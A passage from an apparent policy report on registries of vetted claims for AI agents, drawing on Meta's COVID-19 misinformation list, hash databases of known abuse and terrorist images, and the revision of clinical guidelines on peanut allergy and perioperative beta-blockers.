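Language made matching harder. Moderators' detailed guidelines were only in English, and the Board asked Meta to translate them. It cited an independent assessment of Meta's moderation in Israel and Palestine, which had found that moderators' lack of language skills was one cause of wrongful removals in Arabic. Meta refused, saying that all its reviewers are fluent in English and that translations would lag behind frequent changes to the guidelines.

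### The man-made virus entry

Since early in the pandemic, Facebook had been showing posts with what it called conspiracy theories about the origin of the virus to fewer people. On 8 February 2021 it began to delete them. In *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation*, Rosen, the company's vice president for integrity, announced several additions to the list of claims Facebook removes. They included the claims that "COVID-19 is man-made or manufactured", that vaccines don't prevent the diseases they target, and that catching a disease is safer than getting the vaccine. Rosen called the claims "debunked" and said that Facebook had consulted the WHO and other health organisations. Facebook began enforcing the new rules immediately and could remove pages or accounts that kept sharing the claims.

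The entry fitted official opinion at the time. The next day an international team that the WHO had sent to Wuhan called a laboratory incident "extremely unlikely". But at the end of March the WHO's director-general said that all hypotheses remained open, and in mid-May eighteen scientists published a letter in *Science* asking for a proper investigation. On 26 May President Biden gave US intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the virus's origin. That afternoon Facebook dropped the entry after 107 days, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19" and advice from health experts.

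Meta's list had no "unsettled" verdict, so the claim went straight from forbidden to permitted. Rosen's notice did not mention the posts that Facebook had already deleted.

Facebook also seems to have applied the entry to claims its wording did not cover. A virus can escape from a laboratory without being man-made, for instance if researchers collected it from bats. But according to an internal Facebook email from June 2021, the company had started removing the "Wuhan lab leak theory". The House Judiciary Committee's *The Censorship-Industrial Complex* (2024) quotes this email and also treats the lab-leak and man-made claims as the same. If Facebook's staff read the entry this way, a language model sorting claims for an agent might well do the same.

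The entry also seems to fail the third test. Drinking bleach as a cure can kill someone within hours, but Rosen did not explain how believing that the virus came from a laboratory would put anyone in imminent danger.

### Entries that nobody reviewed

Meta dropped this entry within months because the origin of the virus was front-page news. The other entries were less likely to be reviewed. The Oversight Board found that Meta had also changed its position on a claim about the disease's death rate, and asked whether it had re-evaluated the rest of the list now that there were vaccines, milder variants and better information. Meta answered that it had no information suggesting the claims were no longer false or dangerous, but it had never asked the health authorities again or consulted other experts.

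An entry can become entrenched without anyone intending it. A keeper that doesn't ask for new information receives none, and takes that as a reason to leave the entry alone. Meanwhile, its software deletes posts by people who disagree with the entry.

The authorities' claims needed re-checking as much as anyone else's. In March 2020 the WHO told the public that COVID-19 was not airborne. By 2022 the list included the claim that COVID-19 cannot spread through the air.

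In April 2023 the Board recommended that Meta review every claim at fixed intervals, such as every three or six months, take public comments, publish its reasons and log changes. The list had no such log, so users couldn't tell when an entry had been added or removed. The WHO ended the emergency about two weeks later, on 5 May. Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a PAO on the Removal of COVID-19 Misinformation*, which includes the company's formal reply of June 2023, says that the first test, whether there was an emergency, was no longer met and that Meta would therefore not review the claims one by one. In countries that still had an emergency, Meta would delete listed claims only when someone brought them to its attention. It agreed to explain that "false" meant false on the best evidence at the last review, and to consider archiving the entries it no longer enforced.

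The company understandably did not want to pay for a review of a list it was about to retire, so nobody knows how many of the 80 entries were wrong, and whoever keeps the next list has little to learn from.

Ending the list with the emergency at least kept it from lingering like the EU's on-hold health claims. A registry could similarly attach an expiry condition to each entry, but one condition won't suit them all. A poisonous cure is as dangerous after an emergency as during it, and Meta kept a separate, permanent rule against such cures, giving "black salve cures cancer" as its example.

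### Pressure from the White House

Facebook added the entry on the claim that COVID-19 was man-made 19 days after Biden became president. A congressional committee and several courts have since examined whether his officials caused the change.

The strongest evidence comes from internal Facebook emails, which the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee obtained by subpoena after threatening to hold Zuckerberg in contempt of Congress. In July 2021 Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked why the company had removed the man-made theory. An employee replied that it had been "under pressure from the [Biden] administration and others to do more" and added, "We shouldn't have done it." A month earlier Zuckerberg had told colleagues that when the company compromises its standards because of pressure from an administration "in either direction, we'll often regret it later".

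The emails also suggest why a private keeper might give way to a government. Clegg wrote that the company had "bigger fish to fry" with the administration. According to the committee, these included rules on moving data between countries. According to another email, the Surgeon General wanted Facebook to remove true information about side effects. The government had influence over the company because the company needed other things from it, whereas Stigler's theory concerns industries that capture their regulators.

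Zuckerberg repeated the complaint publicly in an August 2024 letter to the committee's chairman. The Washington Times (2024) quotes him as saying that "the government pressure was wrong" and that Meta had made choices it would not make again. PBS's *Zuckerberg says the White House pressured Facebook to ‘censor’ some COVID-19 content* reports his account that officials had pressed the company for months, even over humour and satire. He also accepted in the letter that the decisions had been Meta's own. According to Dillon's *Zuckerberg's letter to Jordan*, the White House answered that it had encouraged "responsible actions" in a deadly pandemic.

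Two states and five social media users had already sued, and lower courts had ordered officials to stop coercing platforms. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) overturned that order by six votes to three because no plaintiff had shown a substantial risk of future harm that the order would prevent. The majority accepted that officials had played a role in at least some moderation decisions. But it found that platforms had their own reasons to moderate, often used their own judgement, and had begun restricting the plaintiffs' posts before the disputed contacts with officials. It did not decide whether the pressure was lawful. The three dissenting judges called the pressure "blatantly unconstitutional", a phrase that the Louisiana Attorney General's *Victory for free speech in Louisiana!* quotes with approval.

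The case was settled in March 2026 with a consent decree. It bars the Surgeon General, the CDC and the federal cybersecurity agency from threatening five named platforms with punishment to make them suppress protected speech. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Missouri v. Biden, Consent Decree (2026)* (2026) explains that they may still give platforms information and say that a post is wrong. The exchange about heart attacks would therefore remain lawful. Particle.news' *Judge Approves 10-Year Decree Curbing Federal Pressure on Social Media* reports that the decree protects only the plaintiffs' accounts.

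The settlement adds little evidence about 2021 because neither side had a reason to dispute the claim of coercion. The Justice Department (2026) said when announcing it that the Biden administration had "coerced social media companies", but by then the department answered to President Trump, who had said the same. Mike Masnick, a long-standing critic of the lawsuit, argues that the first judge took some quotations out of context and made others up. He also reports, in *murthy v. missouri*, that in 2026 a court dismissed a related suit against disinformation researchers.

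Pressure from the White House probably contributed to the entry, since the company's staff said so within months. It is much less clear that this pressure was the main cause, because the employee also blamed "others" and Facebook had been demoting theories about the virus's origin under the previous president. Users could not have known any of this from the announcement, which mentioned only consultations with health organisations. The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish governments' requests about health claims, but Meta replied that it was not prioritising that level of detail. A claim registry could require its keeper to publish every request from an official or a company to add or drop an entry, so that the public would not have to wait three years for a subpoena to learn about them.

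### The case for removing false claims

Despite these criticisms, the Oversight Board thought Meta had been right to delete dangerous falsehoods during the emergency. The Board had considered gentler alternatives, but fact-checkers could not keep up, and demotion had unpredictable effects because a demoted post could still rank high in the feed of someone who followed many similar pages.

Neutral labels, which Meta put on any post about COVID-19, true or false, did no better. Meta tested showing people each label at most once every three days, once every 30 days or never. None of these changes led to a statistically significant rise in misinformation compared with a group that saw every label. Meta also found that the labels had no detectable effect on whether people read or shared debunked posts, and the company stopped using them.

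The Board also considered the people with the least protection. Meta had told it that 80% of people in high-income countries had received a vaccine dose, compared with 13% in low-income countries. Experts said that misinformation on the platform had fallen substantially after the removals began, but they lacked the data to demonstrate it, and nobody has measured how many lives the policy saved.

The threshold rule for acting under uncertainty supports the Board on some entries. If leaving up a post that recommends a poisonous cure does 50 times as much harm as deleting one that recommends a harmless remedy, Meta should delete the post once there is about a 2% chance that its claim is false. Leaving up a false claim that the virus was man-made would have done little physical harm, so the threshold for that claim should have been much higher. The third test, properly applied, would have separated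 these cases.

### Databases of known files

Platforms have a simpler task when they look for copies of a known image. They use a hash, which is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. Identical files always give the same hash, but nobody can rebuild the picture from it in practice. Companies can therefore share hashes without sharing the illegal images. The process works like this:

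1. An analyst at the IWF looks at an image and decides whether it is illegal under British law.
2. Software calculates its hash and adds it to the list.
3. A platform calculates the hash of each new upload and compares it with the list.
4. If there is a match, the platform blocks the file and may report it.

Changing a single pixel in a picture completely changes its cryptographic hash, so abusers could easily evade a list of such hashes. Platforms therefore also use perceptual hashes, which change little when someone crops or compresses a picture. Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed the best-known one, PhotoDNA, in 2009. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, turns each picture into a string of 256 ones and zeros. The hashes of two unrelated pictures typically differ in about half of those positions, and software usually treats pictures as copies if their hashes differ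 in no more than about 31.

This tolerance matters in practice. After a gunman live-streamed the murder of worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours, including 1.2 million that it blocked at upload. It added more than 800 visibly different versions to GIFCT's shared database.

The lists are large. The IWF confirmed about 291,000 web pages with abuse imagery in 2024, and its hash list has more than two million entries. In the early 2020s GIFCT reported about two million hashes, which represented a few hundred thousand distinct items because one file can have several kinds of hash.

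At this size, even a very accurate matching system can produce false matches. Suppose two unrelated pictures have a one in a trillion chance of matching (an invented figure). A platform that compares a billion uploads a day with two million entries makes two thousand trillion comparisons and gets about 2,000 false matches a day. A person can usually settle each case in seconds by looking at the two pictures, but can rarely settle a dispute about vaccines that quickly.

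### The Wikipedia page that Britain blocked

The IWF also keeps a list of web addresses, which British internet providers use to block pages. On 5 December 2008 it added Wikipedia's article on *Virgin Killer*, a 1976 album by the German rock band Scorpions, because the original cover showed a naked child. The block hid the article's text along with the picture. Some providers showed a "page not found" error, so readers could not tell that the page was blocked.

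To check which Wikipedia pages people requested, the providers sent all their customers' Wikipedia traffic through a few shared computers. A large part of Britain then appeared to share a handful of internet addresses. Wikipedia's volunteers stop vandals by blocking their addresses, so the change had an unplanned side effect: many people who had never seen the album could no longer edit Wikipedia without an account.

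The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, protested. The IWF re-examined the image and still thought it potentially illegal, but on 9 December it removed the page from the list, citing the image's age and wide availability. Shops had sold the album for decades. The software had matched the right page, but the analysts no longer thought that blocking it did any good.

Four days is fast compared with any other entry on these lists, but few sites are as well known as Wikipedia. The owner of a small site might never learn why visitors had stopped coming.

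### Secret entries and appeals

The IWF can't publish its list of addresses, because people could use it to find child abuse images. But outsiders can't easily find mistakes in a secret list. In 2009 WikiLeaks published what it said was the blocklist of Australia's media regulator, though the regulator disputed parts of that description. The entries included the website of a Queensland dentist, apparently because criminals had once hijacked it, so the entry may have been correct at first and later become outdated.

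Independent inspection can partly replace publication. In a 2014 human rights audit of the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), Ken Macdonald, a former head of public prosecutions in England and Wales, recommended that a senior legal figure inspect its decisions. Owners of blocked content can also appeal to the IWF.

GIFCT has drawn more criticism. The legal scholar evelyn douek in 2020 called arrangements like this "content cartels", in which large platforms decide together what to suppress and outsiders cannot check the result. Each member company decides what to do about a match, so a user who wins an appeal on one platform may still have the same content flagged by the same entry on another. Terrorist videos can also be evidence. Human rights groups collect footage of war crimes in Syria, and platforms have deleted some of it along with propaganda.

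A moderator wrongly added a cartoon of Colombian police beating a man to Meta's private matching database, and the software then deleted copies of it. In 2022 the Oversight Board found that 215 people had appealed and 98% of them had won. Meta restored their posts, but the successful appeals didn't lead it to remove the cartoon from the database until the case reached the Board. Whoever runs a registry should reopen an entry automatically once a few users have successfully challenged it.

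### Why a file match suits a registry better

A match involves two claims, that this file is a copy of a listed file and that the listed file is illegal. Anyone with both files can check the first, and new research won't change the answer. The second needs judgement, but the analyst is judging a fixed picture against a written law, so another analyst can repeat the assessment. Meta's entries could be checked neither by comparing files nor by applying a written law to a fixed picture.

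| Claim | What software must recognise | What could overturn the entry |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccines cause heart attacks | Any wording of the claim, but not reports of myocarditis | New safety data |
| The virus is man-made | Any wording of the claim, but not an accidental leak | New evidence about its origin |
| This picture is a known abuse image | A near-identical picture | A second look at the same picture, or a new law |
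| This video is known terrorist material | A near-identical video | The same, or a legitimate reason for posting it |

The advantage disappears when platforms look for images that nobody has assessed. In 2022 The New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his son's swollen groin for a doctor. No hash list would have contained the photographs, but Google flagged them with software that predicts whether a new picture shows abuse. The police cleared the father, yet Google refused to reopen his account.

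The pharmacy recall is closer to a file match, because the batch number on the box either is or isn't H2207. The registry's keeper would still have to decide what an agent may do after a match. Locking a batch, like blocking an upload, is easy to undo, but closing someone's account or reporting them to the police can do lasting damage. An agent should not do either until a person has looked at the match.

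## Clinical guidelines

It is often hard to establish whether a treatment works, so doctors rely on clinical guidelines. These are sets of recommendations that medical societies and public bodies publish on how to care for people with a particular condition. A registry for medical agents would probably take many of its entries from these guidelines. But a recommendation combines a claim about what a treatment does with a judgement about whether the treatment is worth having, and an agent needs to distinguish between the two.

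### How a panel turns studies into advice

The best-known method for keeping them apart is GRADE, short for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. *Evidence-Based Clinical Recommendations on the Appropriateness of Prescriptions and Diagnostic Tests*, which covers food allergy in children, applies it in roughly these steps:

1. The panel asks a narrow question that names the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcomes that matter. For example, among infants with severe eczema, does eating peanut rather than avoiding it lower the chance of an allergy at age five?
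2. Researchers search for every relevant study and pool the results where they can.
3. They rate the certainty of the evidence for each important outcome. Randomised trials, which assign people to treatments by chance, start at "high", and other studies usually start at "low". The rating falls if the studies are biased, contradict each other, fit the question poorly, leave a wide margin of error or seem to be missing unfavourable results. Evidence from non-randomised studies can move up, for instance if the effect is very large.
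4. The panel weighs the benefits against the harms, along with cost, fairness, practicality and what patients want. It then recommends for or against the treatment.

"High" certainty means the panel is very confident that the true effect is close to the estimate, and "very low" means the two probably differ substantially. *Methods for trustworthy nutritional recommendations NutriRECS* acknowledges that dividing a continuous scale into four levels is somewhat arbitrary. Panels rate the strength of their advice separately. In the World Health Organization's blood pressure guideline, *Hypertension Pharmacological Treatment in Adults*, a strong recommendation means the panel is confident that the benefits outweigh the harms, and a conditional one means they probably do.

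The two ratings can differ. Doctors have only weak evidence on how best to reverse a blood thinner in someone who is bleeding into the brain, but a panel may still strongly recommend trying, because the patient could die within hours. Large trials show that daily aspirin prevents some first heart attacks but causes some serious bleeds, and a panel can be sure of both effects yet leave the choice to the patient. An agent that read "strong" as "well proven" would misunderstand the first recommendation, so a registry should publish both ratings.

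Many clinical guidelines lack a standard rating of their evidence, a date for their next update, or both. Of the 227 guidelines in *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents*, 41% used the GRADE system to rate evidence, and only 34% said when their authors would next update them.

### What guidelines achieve

In 1993 Jeremy Grimshaw and Ian Russell reviewed 59 rigorous evaluations of guidelines. All but four found that doctors' care had improved. Only 11 measured patients' health, and nine of those found that it had improved. A much larger review by Grimshaw and colleagues in 2004 found smaller effects. Adherence to the guidelines typically rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on how hospitals promoted them, and reminders at the moment of decision raised it most.

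Some of the clearest evidence that following guidelines improves survival comes from heart disease. In 2006 Eric Peterson and colleagues compared 350 US hospitals that treated heart attacks and unstable angina. Where a hospital's adherence to the guidelines was ten percentage points higher, its patients had about 10% lower odds of dying in hospital. Well-run hospitals may do other things better too, so the difference can't be attributed entirely to the guidelines. But many of the recommended drugs had reduced deaths in large trials, so the guidelines probably explain part of it.

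American adults received about 55% of the care that experts recommended for them, according to a 2003 study by Elizabeth McGlynn and colleagues. If agents raised that to 95%, they would multiply both the good done by correct recommendations and the harm done by wrong ones by about 1.7.

### Keeping peanuts from infants

In 1998 British guidelines advised families with a history of allergy to keep peanuts away from their infants, and mothers to avoid them during pregnancy and breastfeeding. The American Academy of Pediatrics gave similar advice in 2000. *What is causing the rise in food allergy?* says that the academy told parents of high-risk children to wait until age three before giving them peanuts. *Early introduction of foods to prevent food allergy* says that such advice was based only on expert opinion.

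The academy withdrew the advice in 2008 because studies had failed to show that avoidance prevented allergy, but it did not yet tell parents to give infants peanut early. Some researchers already suspected that parents should, because Jewish children in Britain were ten times as likely to have a peanut allergy as Israeli children of similar ancestry. British infants typically ate no peanut in their first year, while Israeli infants started at about seven months, often with a peanut and maize snack called Bamba.

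The two groups of families might have differed in other ways, so the researchers ran a trial called LEAP (Learning Early about Peanut Allergy), reported in *Randomized Trial of Peanut Consumption in Infants at Risk for Peanut Allergy* (Du Toit, Roberts and colleagues, 2015). They randomly assigned 640 infants aged 4 to 10 months, all with severe eczema, egg allergy or both, to eat peanut several times a week or avoid it until age five. They then fed nearly all the children peanut under supervision to see who reacted. Among those whose skin test had shown no sensitivity at the start, 13.7% of the avoiders and 1.9% of the eaters were allergic. Among those who had shown slight sensitivity, the figures were 35.3% and 10.6%.

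Researchers discovered the error partly because Israeli parents had not been following the British and American advice to keep peanuts from infants. If one registry had governed meal-planning agents in all three countries, Israeli infants would have avoided peanuts too, and the researchers would have had no difference between the countries to notice.

The guidelines changed fairly quickly after LEAP. Medical societies issued an interim statement, *Consensus communication on early peanut introduction and the prevention of peanut allergy*, in August 2015. A full US guideline followed in January 2017. It advised introducing peanut at 4 to 6 months for infants with severe eczema or egg allergy, after an allergy test, and at about 6 months for those with milder eczema. Other infants could start whenever it suited the family.

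This caution about whom to cover limited how much allergy the advice could prevent. *Defining the window of opportunity and target populations to prevent peanut allergy* estimates that giving peanut early to all infants would cut peanut allergy across the population by 77%, while giving it early only to infants with severe eczema would cut it by 4.6%, because most children who become allergic come from the much larger lower-risk groups. In 2021, new US guidance extended early introduction to nearly all infants.

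Doctors took longer to change. Gupta, Bilaver and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of Pediatrician Awareness and Implementation of the Addendum Guidelines*, surveyed US paediatricians in the second half of 2018. Of the 93% who knew of the 2017 guideline, only 29% said they followed it fully, and 64% followed parts of it. A third of the doctors using it reported trouble understanding or applying it, and more than a third reported that parents feared a reaction. Only about 5% of the doctors invited responded, and they were probably more interested in the subject than most.

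According to *Real-World LEAP Implementation*, Australian guidelines stopped advising parents to keep peanut from infants in 2008, but most parents in a large study still avoided it throughout their child's first year. After the guidelines began recommending peanut in 2016, the share of Melbourne infants who ate it before their first birthday rose from under 30% to over 85%. A registry keeper that deletes a bad entry may therefore also need to publish the opposite advice, at least for people who acted on the old entry.

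Recent US data suggest that the new advice is working. In *Guidelines for Early Food Introduction and Patterns of Food Allergy* (2025), Stanislaw Gabryszewski and colleagues used medical records to follow children up to age three. Of those who entered the study before the guidance, 0.79% were diagnosed with peanut allergy, compared with 0.53% after the 2015 statement and 0.45% after the 2017 guideline. Their hospital, the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, estimates that early exposure prevents about one food allergy for every 200 infants. The American Academy of Pediatrics (2025) reports that peanut allergy fell by 27.2% after the first guidance, less than the one-third drop that the raw percentages imply.

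Diagnoses can fall because doctors test less often, and the study had no comparison group that never got the new advice. When researchers in Melbourne tested infants directly, peanut allergy had fallen only from 3.1% to 2.6%, which could be chance. *Rising trends in infant ER encounters for food-induced allergic reactions* reports more emergency visits in the same period, though infants who eat these foods earlier will also have their first reactions earlier. LEAP leaves little doubt that eating peanut early protects high-risk infants, but it is much less certain how many allergies the new guidelines have prevented.

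### Beta-blockers before surgery

Beta-blockers slow the heart and lower blood pressure, so they might protect patients from the strain of surgery. In 1999 a Dutch team led by Don Poldermans published DECREASE I, the first of a series of trials. The researchers had stopped the trial early because far more patients seemed to be surviving on the drug.

The claim soon spread to other lists. In 2001 a report for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality ranked giving beta-blockers around the time of surgery as the second-best safety practice it assessed, according to *A nationwide observational cohort study of the relationship between beta-blockade and survival*. *Quantity Over Quality* adds that the National Quality Forum included the drugs in its *30 Safe Practices for Better Healthcare*, and that other US bodies made their use a measure of hospital quality. Hospitals then had a reason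 to use the drugs whether or not their doctors found the trial convincing.

In May 2008 a far larger trial, POISE, reported on more than 8,000 patients. Those who took a beta-blocker had fewer heart attacks but more strokes, and more of them died. The European Society of Cardiology nevertheless recommended beta-blockers for many surgical patients in its guideline of August 2009. The guideline panel, which Poldermans chaired, had counted the DECREASE trials alongside POISE. This made the effect on deaths look neutral and left the reduction in heart attacks as the deciding benefit.

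In November 2011 the Erasmus Medical Centre in Rotterdam dismissed Poldermans for breaches of research integrity, which he said were unintentional. Its investigators concluded that the data in one DECREASE trial were fictitious, and they couldn't find any patient record forms for another. They didn't examine DECREASE I, because their remit covered only the previous ten years, and nobody has shown that its results were false.

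In 2013 researchers pooled the nine trials that remained, with 10,529 patients. In the beta-blocker groups 162 of 5,264 patients died (3.1%), compared with 129 of 5,265 (2.5%) on placebo. This was a relative increase of 27%, though the margin of error ran from 1% to 60% and POISE supplied most of the data. The figures in *Beta-blocker efficacy across different cardiovascular indications* imply that treating 1,000 patients would prevent about 14 heart attacks but cause about 5 deaths and 3 strokes. An agent that counted only heart attacks would have judged the drug beneficial.

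The same researchers estimated that abandoning the European advice could prevent up to 10,000 deaths a year in the United Kingdom. They got this figure by applying the trials' result to all the roughly 47,000 deaths that follow moderate- and high-risk operations each year. But many of those deaths were among patients whom the guideline had not led to start a beta-blocker, so the true number must be much lower.

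Some cardiologists thought that POISE had started beta blockers at too high a dose too close to the operation, and that raising the dose slowly over weeks would be safe. That may be right, but the main evidence for the slower method came from the DECREASE trials. In August 2013 the European and American societies jointly advised against routinely starting beta blockers before surgery. A new European guideline a year later still let doctors consider starting them in certain high-risk patients, and continued to support their use in people who already took them.

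### Where the years went

| Stage | Peanuts | Beta-blockers |
|---|---|---|
| Discovering the error | 15 years, from the US advice to LEAP | Over 8 years, from DECREASE I to POISE |
| Changing the text | 6 months to an interim statement, 23 months to a full US guideline | Over 6 years from POISE to the new European guideline, including almost 3 after the misconduct became public |
| Changing practice | Incomplete in 2018, when 29% of US paediatricians who knew the guideline fully followed it | No reliable European figure seems to exist |

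Agents that check a registry could shorten the last of these delays from years to hours. They would not by themselves speed up discovery, which took longest in both cases, and they could slow it by removing differences like the one between British and Israeli infants. LEAP took more than eight years from its first recruits to its results, partly because the researchers had to wait for the infants to turn five.

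The long delay in revising the European text was avoidable. If each registry entry had listed the studies it depended on, software could have marked the beta-blocker entry as "under review" the day Erasmus announced its findings. Agents could then have passed new cases to a doctor while the keeper decided on new advice. Copies of the advice need to be marked too. The advice in the US safety report was not amended until 2013, five years after POISE.

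### How often recommendations fail

*A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals* (Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues, 2019) found 396 "medical reversals" among 3,017 trials, or 13%. In a medical reversal, a randomised trial finds that an established practice is no better than what it replaced or than doing less. One reversal concerned long compression stockings, which national guidelines recommended for preventing blood clots after a stroke. Clots formed in 10% of patients with stockings and 10.5% of those without, and the stockings caused more side effects.

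Many of those trials tested new treatments, which can't be reversals. Of the 1,644 that tested established treatments, 24% found reversals. *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* found 64 reversals in cancer journals, or 13% of the trials of established practices. Researchers mostly test practices they already doubt, so these percentages don't apply to medicine as a whole. Some reversals are also not final. Systematic reviews confirmed 53% of those Herrera-Perez and colleagues listed, while the rest had inconclusive reviews or none.

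Another way to estimate the failure rate is to check which recommendations panels keep. Neuman, Goldstein and colleagues (2014) took 619 of the strongest recommendations from US heart guidelines and looked for them in the next edition. The panels had kept 80.0%, weakened or reversed 9.2%, and dropped 10.8%. They kept 90.5% of recommendations based on several randomised trials but only 73.7% of those based on opinion. Outright reversals are rarer. *Recommendation Reversals in Gastroenterology Clinical Practice Guidelines* reports only 11 in 129 guidelines, using a narrow definition that excluded cases where a new recommendation replaced the old one.

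A recommendation that survives may still be wrong, as the European panel's 2009 advice on beta-blockers was. But the quality of the evidence gives a registry's keeper some idea of which entries to recheck first, and most entries lack the best kind. *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association* (Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues, 2019) found that only 8.5% of US and 14.2% of European heart recommendations rested on several randomised trials or one large one. Even among firm instructions to do or not do something, the shares were 12.9% and 21.3%.

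The position has barely improved. Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues (2025), in *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology*, examined 76 guidelines from 2013 to 2024. Of the recommendations, 14.1% were in the top evidence class and 46.0% were in the lowest, which means expert opinion. Of the 47 European guidelines, 45 did not report a systematic literature search. A positive list that demanded top-class evidence would exclude about six in seven of these recommendations, many of which are probably sound, since practices such as listening to a patient's heart don't need a trial to justify them.

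### How fast guidelines age

In *Validity of the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality clinical practice guidelines* (2001), Paul Shekelle and colleagues checked 17 US guidelines against newer research and asked the original panels whether the guidelines were still valid. They found that seven needed a major update, six needed a minor one, and three were still valid, but reached no conclusion about the remaining one. They estimated that half of such guidelines are out of date after 5.8 years, and advised checking each one every three years.

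Recommendations in the same guideline can go out of date at different speeds. Of 113 recommendations from four Spanish guidelines, 8% needed updating within a year and 22% within four years. Guidelines are also already dated when they are published. *Up‐to‐dateness of German patient versions of clinical practice guidelines* found a median of 25 months between the search for studies and publication.

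US heart guidelines generally get a full revision every five years, with checks for new data in between, according to the *2016 AHA/ACC Guideline on the Management of Patients* (2016). Suppose 6% of a list of 1,000 recommendations go out of date each year and the list's keeper corrects them only every five years. Each outdated recommendation then waits an average of two and a half years for correction, so on average about 150 are out of date at any time.

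### Money on the panel

As Stigler's theory predicts, companies want to influence the guidelines that cover their products. In 2011 Jennifer Neuman, Deborah Korenstein and colleagues examined 14 guidelines on diabetes and high cholesterol from the United States and Canada. Of the 288 panel members, 150 (52%) had financial conflicts of interest. The share was 16% on government-sponsored panels and 69% on the others. Of the 73 members who had formally declared no conflict, eight had one.

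It is harder to show that the money changes the advice. In 2020 Camilla Hansen Nejstgaard and colleagues pooled four studies of 86 guidelines. Guidelines whose authors had financial conflicts of interest were 26% more likely to favour the drug or device in question, but the margin of error ran from 7% less likely to 69% more likely. When the team added advisory committee reports, opinion pieces and reviews, the estimate was still 26% and was statistically significant. But companies may choose to pay experts who already like their products, which would produce the same pattern even if the payments didn't change the experts' advice.

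In 2011 the US Institute of Medicine recommended that people with conflicts of interest make up only a minority of a panel and never chair it. The Guidelines International Network went further in 2015, recommending that nobody with a direct financial conflict help decide a recommendation's direction or strength. People with such conflicts can still give the panel information, which matters in fields where nearly every expert has worked with industry. Since 2014 a US government database has published companies' payments to doctors, so outsiders can check what panel members declare.

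These rules would not have stopped the chairman of the 2009 European panel from judging his own trials, which was the panel's most serious conflict. A registry's keeper should stop people from voting on entries that depend on their own research, whoever paid for it. Conflict rules also offer little protection against a politician who can replace the whole panel, as the US health secretary did with the country's vaccine advisers in June 2025.

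### Guidelines that change continuously

During the COVID-19 pandemic, several bodies began to publish "living" guidelines, which they revise one recommendation at a time as evidence arrives. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) describes how NICE, which writes guidelines for England's health service, maintained 26 of them. Its staff searched for new studies every week, checked on unfinished trials every month and could consult a standing panel of experts.

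After a decision to update, the new text took an average of 29 days to appear. Half of the COVID-19 recommendations lasted less than 739 days, and half of those about drugs lasted less than 335. Earlier, whole NICE guidelines had a median lifespan of 60 months. These lifespans are not quite comparable, because a guideline counts as outdated only when enough of it has changed, and NICE ended many of the COVID-19 recommendations by withdrawing or merging them. If the keeper of the 1,000 recommendations above could spot each change immediately and publish a correction in 29 days, about five would be out of date at any time instead of 150.

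A keeper can't always spot a change at once, and may have good reason to wait for more evidence. On 16 June 2020, British researchers announced that the steroid dexamethasone reduced deaths among severely ill COVID-19 patients, and the British government approved its use that afternoon. The World Health Organization recommended steroids in its living guideline on 2 September, after researchers had pooled seven trials. The British decision proved right and presumably saved lives during those eleven weeks, but acting on every first announcement would also have meant approving some treatments that later failed.

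McFarlane and colleagues give no cost for NICE's work, but the check of the four Spanish guidelines suggests how much labour is involved. It took 43 people about 1,171 hours. They searched 39,136 references and found 69 that might change one of the 113 sampled recommendations. Language models could now do much of that reading, but people would still have to judge what the new studies meant. In the Spanish check, the clinical experts and the methods specialist agreed poorly about which studies mattered.

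Most recommendations don't need weekly attention, so a registry's keeper could save effort by watching the ones that change quickly, which in NICE's data were those about drugs. The keeper would also have to date and number each version, and agents would have to check for a new version before each decision.

### Medical AI that follows guidelines

Access to guidelines can greatly improve a language model's medical answers. In a 2025 paper in *Nature Cancer*, Dyke Ferber and colleagues gave GPT-4 a searchable library of cancer guidelines and other documents, along with tools for reading scans and tissue slides. On 20 realistic patient cases, its coverage of the points experts expected rose from 30.3% to 87.2%, partly because of the other tools. The system cited the relevant guidelines accurately only 75.5% of the time, so a citation alone didn't show that a guideline supported the advice.

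Yu He Ke and colleagues, also in 2025, tested how well language models could judge whether patients were fit for surgery. With guidelines to consult, GPT-4 was right 96.4% of the time, compared with 86.6% for doctors and nurses. The test used only 14 scenarios. Current models know more medicine than GPT-4 did, so they would probably gain less from consulting the guidelines.

Guidelines can also correct what a model learned from old text. Juraj Vladika and colleagues (2025) collected 512 medical questions whose answers had changed over time in systematic reviews. All eight models they tested tended to rely on outdated knowledge. Looking up a guideline helps only if the library is newer than the model's training data. If a hospital last updated its copy in 2013, the older advice on beta-blockers could override a model whose training data covered the DECREASE scandal.

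Even a current guideline does not fit every patient. The US heart societies say that theirs suit "most, but not all, circumstances" and should not replace clinical judgement. In 2005 Cynthia Boyd and colleagues applied every relevant guideline to a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with five common conditions, including diabetes and osteoporosis. She would take 12 medicines, some of which could interact or make another condition worse. An agent that looked up each condition separately would find a valid entry for every prescription. A registry could reduce this risk by recording which patients the original trials excluded.

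Tests of AI systems that follow guidelines can easily miss both problems, because researchers often use guidelines to decide which answers are correct. Ke and colleagues used both guidelines and expert judgement. By a similar standard, a system advising European surgeons in 2010 could have earned full marks for telling them to start patients on beta-blockers.

Measuring what happens to patients avoids this circularity. In 2025, OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, reported on an AI assistant they had adapted to Kenyan practice to warn clinicians about possible mistakes. Over 39,849 visits, independent doctors who read the records found that clinicians with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% of the others said they did not feel better, a difference that could be due to chance.

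## The US vaccine schedule and the software that follows it

A US federal committee decides which vaccines people should have and at what age, and software in clinics and state health departments already turns this official schedule into reminders. Since June 2025, a political fight over who maintains the schedule has spread to the software, which can now follow any of the competing sets of rules.

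### From a vote to a reminder

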